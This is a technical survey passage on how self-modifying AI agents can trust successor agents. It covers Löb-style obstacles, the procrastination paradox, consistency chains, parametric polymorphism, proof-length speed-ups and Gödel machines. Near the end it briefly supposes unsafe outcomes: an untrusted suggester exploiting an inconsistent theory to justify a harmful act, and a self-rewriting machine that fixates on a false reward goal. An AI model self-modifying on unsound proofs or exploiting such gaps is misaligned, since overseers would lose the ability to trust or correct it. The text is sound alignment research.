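### Why a better guard cannot repair full trust

No computable endless chain with full reflection can be sound. Let S_0, S_1, S_2 and so on be any such chain, with each S_n proving reflection for S_{n+1}. Imagine that agent n presses a button unless S_n proves that a later agent will press it. Self-reference gives a formula P(n) with this meaning:

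P(n) ↔ S_n does not prove "P(m) holds for some m > n".

S_n proves that either agent n + 1 presses the button or S_{n+1} proves that a later agent will. In the second case, by reflection for S_{n+1}, a later agent does press it. So S_n proves that some agent after n presses the button. This holds for every n, so each agent leaves the button to a later one, no agent ever presses it, and every S_n has proved a false sentence. Yudkowsky calls this the procrastination paradox.

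The false sentence has the form "there is an x such that, for all y, …", and the argument uses reflection only for sentences of that form. A theory that proves no false sentence of this form is called 2-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, state the general result that no program can list a sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. They also investigate whether such a sequence can exist if no program can list it. The answer depends on, among other things, the level of consistency and how complex the sequence may be. An agent would have little use for a sequence that no program can list, since it could not compute its child's theory.

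### An endless chain that is sound

Fallenstein describes work with Paul Christiano that keeps a guard but asks each theory only to prove the next one consistent. C_n is PA plus the axiom

if n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Con(C_{n+1}),

where ZFC is ZF with the axiom of choice. If ZFC is consistent, every C_n is consistent, by an argument like the one for Herreshoff's chain. Each axiom is then true, so every C_n is sound.

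Consistency is enough for goals that are Π1 sentences, since PA refutes every false Π1 sentence and C_{n+1} includes PA. "Do not destroy the world" can be such a goal if the world is computable and a finite computation can check whether it still exists at a given time. "Press the button eventually" is not a Π1 goal, since no finite search can refute it.

Each generation's theory is still strictly weaker than the one before, since C_n proves everything that C_{n+1} proves and also proves Con(C_{n+1}), which C_{n+1} cannot. But logicians often measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, and this ordinal never increases along the chain. Since an ordinal cannot decrease infinitely many times, it is eventually constant. Fallenstein conjectured that it is the same as PA's for every C_n.

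Each C_n is equivalent to PA plus a true Π1 sentence, and adding such sentences to PA never makes more functions provably total. A distant descendant can therefore prove the same functions total as the first agent, though it may have to use different programs to compute some of them.

The guard can also refer to contradictions in C_0 instead of in ZFC. One then has to assume only that PA is consistent, that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, and so on through every finite stage, which is much weaker than assuming that ZFC is consistent.

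### Safe for κ steps

Fallenstein's other approach, parametric polymorphism, lets parent and child use exactly the same theory. Let Tκ be PA with an extra constant κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number, and with the following axiom for every formula φ(κ):

if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The formula may contain other variables, such as one for the child's act. An agent performs an act only if Tκ proves that the world will stay safe for κ steps.

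Suppose building a child takes one step, which the parent can prove safe. If κ is 0, there is nothing more to show. Otherwise, the child will act only on a proof in Tκ that its act keeps the world safe for κ steps. The axiom lets the parent conclude that the child's act keeps the world safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the first step gives κ steps, so the parent may build the child. The child can build its own child by the same argument, so the chain can continue indefinitely.

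If PA is sound, every theorem of Tκ is true whichever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the new axioms are vacuous. Suppose every theorem is true when κ is n. When κ is n + 1, each new axiom has the form "if Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(n)", which holds because any theorem φ(κ) is true when κ is n. So if Tκ proves that an act is safe for κ steps, the act is safe for every finite number of steps. Tκ cannot prove that all its theorems are true for every κ, since it would then prove its own consistency.

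No generation loses axioms or short proofs here, but the short proofs come with a condition. With 0 = 1 as φ, the new axiom gives

if κ > 0, then Con(Tκ).

Tκ can therefore prove in about log m symbols that, if κ > 0, it has no contradiction of at most m symbols. Proving this without the condition takes at least m^ε symbols. Tκ cannot remove the condition by proving κ > 0, because its theorems must also hold when κ is 0. The conditions κ > 0, κ > 1, κ > 2, ... correspond to the levels in the hierarchy, because Tκ with the assumption κ > k + 1 proves the consistency of Tκ with the assumption κ > k.

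The approach suits goals that an agent can maintain one step at a time. If the goal is instead that someone presses the button within κ steps, a proof in Tκ that an act achieves this must also be correct when κ is 0. The act itself therefore has to press the button, which prevents the agent from procrastinating but also from planning for a later press.

### Proving that a proof will exist

Earlier work by Soares and Fallenstein had shown that some proof-based agents can approve similar successors when they can prove that their environment has certain basic properties. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) showed that causal graphs with a particular structure have such properties.

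A later proposal, *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), changes what the parent has to prove. In its example, someone either offers a program chocolate or asks whether it accepts another program as its successor. Every program in the line should take the chocolate. If a program accepts a successor only when T proves that the successor's whole line will take the chocolate, the program cannot accept itself, by Löb's theorem.

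The proposal redefines a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves to be good. The definition refers to itself, but only inside "T proves", so ordinary self-reference makes it legitimate. A program can now accept Y whenever T proves that Y is good. To accept itself, it only needs to show that

if T proves that Y is good, then T proves that Y is good,

which is trivial. The successor theory is again T, so no axioms or short proofs disappear. If T is sound, every program in the line takes the chocolate. But the parent proves only that each successor will come with a proof. It cannot prove that all such proofs are correct, and it has no limit on how long they will be.

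The program rejects some harmless successors, such as one that accepts Y after finding a proof that T proves Y is good, but not the proof that Y is good. To approve this successor, T would have to show that whatever T proves to be provable is provable, which PA cannot do in general. The design therefore excludes successors that rely on the reflection rule, and with them the savings in proof length that Parikh discovered. The post calls the solution brittle and suggests that a better theory would keep track of proof lengths.

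### From proofs to expected utility

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this by using expected utility instead of proof search. An agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self. Their agents use updateless decision theory, choosing what they would have wanted to commit to before making their observations.

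The simplest version of the agent chooses a complete policy, a table that assigns an action to every possible observation. For every policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it, so self-modification is never strictly better if utility depends only on that behaviour. However, the agent must settle all its future choices in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot predict.

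A second version chooses one action at a time. The agent does not know what it will choose later, only that it will follow the same decision rule. Demski and colleagues show that this agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself, but they need strong assumptions. Each modification may change only one entry in the policy. Before the agent has found its best future choice, it must also estimate the value of that choice as accurately as if it knew which choice it was, or else overestimate it.

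These results, which Demski and colleagues call sketches, do not cover agents with limited computation. Such an agent's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, so it would be unwise for the agent to make whatever commitments seem best under them. Demski and colleagues suggest building on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, but a suitable theorem remains a conjecture.

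*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned note online by June 2026, tries to weaken the assumption about future choices. It argues that if the agent's estimate falls short by at most ε, self-modification can look better by at most ε, since the later steps of the proof do not amplify the error. With a suitable learning method, the average error tends to zero over time. The main theorem also assumes a form of independence between the agent's choices in different situations, though the note proposes ways to replace this condition. The note has not been peer reviewed. Its convergence theorem gives no rate, so it does not bound the computation an agent needs before it can rely on its estimates.

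## What a bounded agent gains and risks by adopting a stronger theory

Suppose an agent reasons in T and can write or check proofs of at most L symbols. It considers adopting T′ = T + A. Call a sentence useful if acting on it would help the agent reach its goals. The agent's gain is then the set of useful sentences ψ with

‖ψ‖_{T′} ≤ L < ‖ψ‖_T,

where ‖ψ‖_T counts as infinite if T does not prove ψ.

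An agent limited to proofs of at most L symbols that moves from T to a stronger theory T′ gains the sentences that have such a proof in T′ but not in T. This set is finite, because only finitely many proofs have at most L symbols. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem guarantees enormously shorter proofs for some theorems, but the agent benefits only if some of those theorems are useful to it. A larger L can also make the gain smaller, because a sentence enters the set when L reaches its proof length in T′ and, if T proves it, leaves when L reaches its proof length in T.

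### A lock that opens for a contradiction

Suppose a lock opens for anyone who submits a proof of 0 = 1 in T with at most n symbols. The agent may store something valuable behind the lock only after proving that the lock never opens. If T correctly describes the lock, proving that the lock never opens amounts to proving Con_T(n).

Let L be 10^12, let A be Con(T), and suppose T has finitely many axioms. The table applies the known bounds and ignores constants.

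| Longest proof the lock accepts (n) | Proof length in T + Con(T) | Proof length in T | Part of the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 30 | between 10^6 and 10^9 | no |
| 10^14 | 47 | between 5 × 10^10 and 10^14 | the bounds leave this open |
| 10^16 | 53 | at least 3 × 10^12 | yes |
| 2^1000 | 1,000 | at least 10^295 | yes |

Nobody could submit a proof of 2^1000 symbols, so proving that lock safe has no practical value. A proof of 10^16 symbols would fill about ten petabytes, which a large data centre can store. Adopting Con(T) could therefore matter for the third lock, but T alone is enough for the smallest lock.

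### The same theorem with a condition attached

T alone has a short proof that if T is consistent, the lock never opens. More generally, any proof of ψ in T + A can be turned into a proof of A → ψ in T. The method, which the lecture notes *Lecture 12a* explain for propositional logic, is to put "A →" in front of every line and then fill in the missing steps:

- If a line B is an axiom of T or of logic, A → B follows from B and the logical axiom B → (A → B).
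- If the line is A itself, the new line is A → A, which has a short proof in pure logic.
- If B came from C and C → B by modus ponens, the new proof already contains A → C and A → (C → B). The logical axiom (A → (C → B)) → ((A → C) → (A → B)) and two uses of modus ponens then give A → B.

Each old line becomes a few new ones, which together contain up to six copies of A. If A has 1,000 symbols and the original proof has 200 lines, the copies can total 1.2 million symbols. A calculus that lets one suppose A, reason from it and then discharge the supposition avoids most of this repetition. Bonet and Buss studied such rules for propositional logic in *On the Deduction Rule and the Number of Proof Lines*. Removing nested suppositions from a proof increases the number of lines at most slightly more than linearly.

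The method also works for the reflection axioms. A proof uses only finitely many of them, so their conjunction becomes the condition. If a proof uses the reflection rule to infer φ from Prov_T(⌜φ⌝), one can add the implication Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ as a further condition.

An agent that declines to adopt A therefore loses almost no information. If its budget covers the extra length, it can still prove A → ψ for every ψ it would have gained. Adoption matters only when the agent acts on ψ without the condition. For example, an agent that may use the lock only after proving that it never opens cannot use it if it has proved only "if T is consistent, the lock never opens".

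### Four ways to strengthen the theory

The table compares four possible additions, using results from earlier sections.

| Addition | What the agent can gain | What makes it safe | Can T prove that this condition holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Con(T) | new theorems, and savings on old ones beyond every computable function | T is Σ1-sound | no |
| Reflection axioms | everything that Con(T) gives, and with uniform reflection also new provably total functions | T is Σ1-sound (local) or sound (uniform) | no |
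| Reflection rule | savings on old theorems, by every function that T proves total | T is Σ1-sound | no |
| Conservative extension | savings on old theorems, from at most polynomial to tower-sized or more | the extension really is conservative | sometimes |

If the safety condition holds, the reflection rule and a conservative extension lead the agent only to conclusions it would reach in T with a large enough budget. The consistency and reflection axioms also lead to conclusions that have no proof in T of any length. An agent that trusts T and lacks only time therefore has more reason to adopt the rule or the extension than to adopt a new axiom.

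ZF can prove that Gödel–Bernays set theory is conservative over it, because the cut-elimination argument requires little more than the totality of the tower function. By inference, a short proof of ψ in Gödel–Bernays gives a short proof in ZF that ZF proves ψ. To act on ψ, an agent that reasons in ZF then needs to apply the reflection rule once. So relying on Gödel–Bernays requires no more trust than relying on the rule.

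### Paying for consistency in T

An agent can also stay with T and prove Con_T(n) for whatever n it needs, with a proof of length close to n. It does not have to search for the proof. Pudlák notes that a program can write these proofs in time polynomial in n, and that a very weak theory of arithmetic can verify that they are correct.

With a budget of 10^12 symbols, the agent may be able to rule out contradictions somewhat longer than any proof it can write, but not vastly longer ones. Ignoring constants, the lower bound of n/(log n)² means that it cannot prove Con_T(n) once n exceeds about 3 × 10^15.

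Checking T′ from within T probably takes much longer proofs. Pudlák's general conjecture is that if T′ proves Con(T), then no polynomial bounds the length of T's proofs of Con_{T′}(n). Chow describes what such a result would mean for a sceptic who accepts only a weak system and regards only finite consistency statements as meaningful. Any proof one could show the sceptic would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, so searching for a contradiction might still seem worthwhile. An agent that reasons in T would be in the same position when considering T + Con(T). It would be in a better position with slow consistency, because Freund and Pakhomov found polynomial-length proofs for that case.

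Even a proof of Con_{T′}(n) would give limited protection. Suppose T′ proves in m symbols that some program never halts, but the program halts after s steps. T′ can refute the claim with a record of the run, which takes about s^k symbols for some constant k, so it has a contradiction of about m + s^k symbols. Con_{T′}(n) rules this out only if s is smaller than about n^(1/k). This suggests that finite consistency protects the agent from false claims with small counterexamples, but not from those whose first counterexample is very large.

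### Finding a short proof

A short proof is useful only if the agent can find it. With an alphabet of 16 symbols, there are about 10^120 strings of 100 symbols, far too many to try them all. Adopting A may shorten a proof from 10^16 symbols to 1,000, which makes it easy to check, but blind search would still not find it. Shortening a proof from 20 symbols to 10 barely changes the time needed to check it, but makes blind search about 10^12 times faster.

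Gödel's 1956 letter to von Neumann asked how much one can improve on blind search. Urquhart reports in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that the letter came to light around 1989 and can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP question. Gödel noted that if a machine could search for a proof of length n in time of order n or n², one could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further.

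Gödel gave two reasons for thinking this possible. First, the only lower bound he could see how to prove was proportional to n. Second, such a machine would reduce the number of steps from N to about log N or (log N)², and mathematicians had already achieved savings of this kind in other finite problems. His example was deciding whether a number is a square modulo a prime, where the law of quadratic reciprocity replaces trial and error.

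Besides proving Gödel's lower bound, Buss showed that even a nondeterministic machine needs time at least on the order of n/log n. Neither bound rules out the fast machine that Gödel imagined. Buss argues informally that no machine can quickly answer every question of whether a sentence has a proof of at most n symbols. He reasons that discovering mathematical truths is inherently hard for people and machines, even when they work together, and that some of the hard questions have this form, with a moderate n. His conclusion is plausible, but proving it would require showing that P and NP differ.

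Gödel's machine would make adopting A more valuable, though it would not settle whether an agent should adopt it. If finding a proof of length n took n² steps, a proof one-tenth as long would take one-hundredth of the time to find, and length would be the main obstacle.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, separate finding proofs from checking them. Their agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. A "suggester", which need not be trustworthy, proposes an alternative together with a proof in T that it is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof fails. In this design, L is the limit on checking, and the search can use any method.

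The choice of theory is then crucial, because the proof check is the only protection against bad suggestions. If T′ is inconsistent, a more capable suggester is more dangerous because it is more likely to find a contradiction and use it to justify a harmful act.

### Credence and stakes

Some invented figures illustrate how the probability of A and the cost of error affect the decision. Suppose that adopting A would let an agent act on 1,000 more sentences, each worth 1 unit if A is true. If A is false, all these acts fail, with a total loss of 50,000 units. An agent with a credence of 0.99 in A expects to gain

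0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 50,000 = 490 units.

With a credence of 0.97 it expects to lose 530 units. It breaks even at 50/51, or about 0.98.

The agent can do better by keeping the condition attached and considering each act separately. Suppose that 990 of the acts would lose 10 units each if A were false, and the other ten would lose 4,010 each. Acting only on the 990 low-risk sentences gives

0.99 × 990 − 0.01 × 9,900 = 881.1 units.

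An agent that can weigh probabilities has little reason to adopt A outright, unless weighing them for each decision takes too much computation. Adopting A makes more sense for an agent that can act only on proofs.

The example assumes that every act fails if A is false. This is too pessimistic for sentences that T also proves, since if T is sound, these are true even if A is false. The danger comes from the sentences that T cannot prove without A. By Carl's theorem, no program can always tell the two kinds apart.

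The risk of adopting a consistency axiom Con(T) includes only the extra loss that adoption causes. If Con(T) is false, T is inconsistent, so an agent that keeps T is also at risk. But T's shortest proof of a contradiction may be far too long for the agent to find, and adding Con(T) can make one short enough to find.

For example, let T be PA + ¬Φ, where Φ is Solovay's sentence. T is inconsistent because PA proves Φ, but its shortest contradiction is gigantic, since a short one would give a short proof of Φ in PA. T does have a short proof that PA proves Φ, and therefore a short proof that T is inconsistent. An agent reasoning in T would never encounter a contradiction, but after adding Con(T) it could derive one almost immediately.

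The reflection axioms imply Con(T), so an agent should be no more confident in them than in Con(T). At the same stakes, adopting them instead of Con(T) is worthwhile only if the additional gain at least equals the expected loss from the extra risk.

### What a Gödel machine could prove about a new axiom

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including its axioms, once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment and its utility function. One part of the program deals with the environment while another searches for rewrites paired with proofs. Each proof must establish a "target theorem", which states that making the rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. An unchanged program would keep searching, so the comparison also covers any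 better rewrite it might find later.

The machine tests "proof techniques", which are programs that output proofs, and gives more time to those with a higher initial probability, so it does not have to try proofs in order of length. If a technique with probability P finds a proof in f steps, the search takes on the order of f/P steps. With 16 equally likely instructions, finding a proof through a ten-instruction technique takes about 10^12 times as long as running that technique alone, however long the proof is. A long proof with a simple pattern may therefore be easier to find than a short proof without one.

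Schmidhuber mentions that the machine might change its axioms to speed up its work. His example is adding theorems that it can already derive, and he ends by asking which useful theorems a practical machine should start with. T can prove that adding one of its own theorems θ is harmless. The possible saving in length is modest, because inserting a proof of θ turns any proof in T + θ into a proof in T:

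‖ψ‖_T ≤ ‖ψ‖_{T+θ} + ‖θ‖_T.

If θ takes 10^9 symbols to prove and the machine needs it in 1,000 separate proofs, the total saving is at most about 10^12 symbols. The reduction in search time may be much greater.

Adding Con(T) could shorten proofs far more, but T cannot prove that it would. An inconsistent T has a short proof of every sentence, so no stronger theory could have more than linear speed-up over it. If T proved that adding Con(T) gives more than linear speed-up, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. This argument and the next are inferences from standard facts.

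Even proving in T that a single sentence ψ belongs to the gain takes a long proof. The claim that ψ has no proof in T of at most L symbols implies that T has no contradiction much shorter than L. By the lower bound for finite consistency statements, a proof of this claim in T needs at least on the order of L/(log L)² symbols. When L is 10^12, this is about 6 × 10^8, ignoring constants. T does have a short proof that if T is consistent, then adding Con(T) greatly shortens the proofs of T's finite consistency statements.

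The machine must also prove that using the new axiom A would have good results. After the change, it would carry out any rewrite that T′ proved worthwhile. To prove in general that such rewrites are worthwhile, T would need to prove reflection for T′, which is impossible if T is consistent and T′ includes T. T might still prove the change worthwhile in special cases, for example if its axioms about the environment guaranteed that no rewrite could do harm. The machine could also use A to guide its search while still requiring a proof in T before each rewrite. T could prove this safe, but the machine would lose the savings in proof length.

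Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine has a similar problem even when it keeps its axioms. To show that a rewrite is better than carrying on, the machine has to predict what it would do if it carried on. But it cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent, in which case it might approve any policy, even the best one by chance. So it cannot prove that the rewrite is strictly better.

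The objection does not apply to every rewrite. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, without the rewrite, the machine would go through a long preparation phase that earns nothing, although it could earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever from now on. Continuing the preparation certainly loses some reward, so a proof that switching is better need not assume that the machine's theory is consistent.

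Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes only that the machine's axioms are consistent, which doesn't guarantee that its target theorems are true. A machine that reasoned in PA + ¬Con(PA) might prove that finding a contradiction in PA would bring a large reward, then rewrite itself to do nothing but search for one.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) shows that any sound proof-based test misses infinitely many real improvements. In its simplest model, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Replacing p with q is an improvement if p scores 0 and q scores 1. A program can list all the replacements that T proves to be improvements, but no program can list exactly the real improvements, because showing that p scores 0 may require showing that it never halts.

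A consistency axiom fills some of these gaps. Suppose p searches for a contradiction in T and outputs 1 if it finds one, while q outputs 1 immediately. Replacing p with q is an improvement because T is consistent. T cannot prove this, but T + Con(T) can. But the same theorem applies to T + Con(T), so no computable list of additional axioms would let the test recognise every improvement.

An agent could run each candidate for a limited time and keep those that score higher, instead of requiring proofs. This always gives an answer and requires no new axioms, but Moser and colleagues show that repeated changes can make the agent worse. Suppose a program can solve 100 tasks, but none within the time limit. Each change lets it solve one more of them in time but leaves it unable to solve another. After 50 changes, its score within the time limit has risen from 0 to 50, while the number of tasks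 it can solve at all has fallen from 100 to 50. They suggest occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that uses estimates to guide its search through a tree of possible self-modifications. The paper reports that the agent outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents on two benchmarks while using less processor time. Such an agent would treat a new axiom as one more source of evidence about a change, and would not have to accept or reject the axiom outright.
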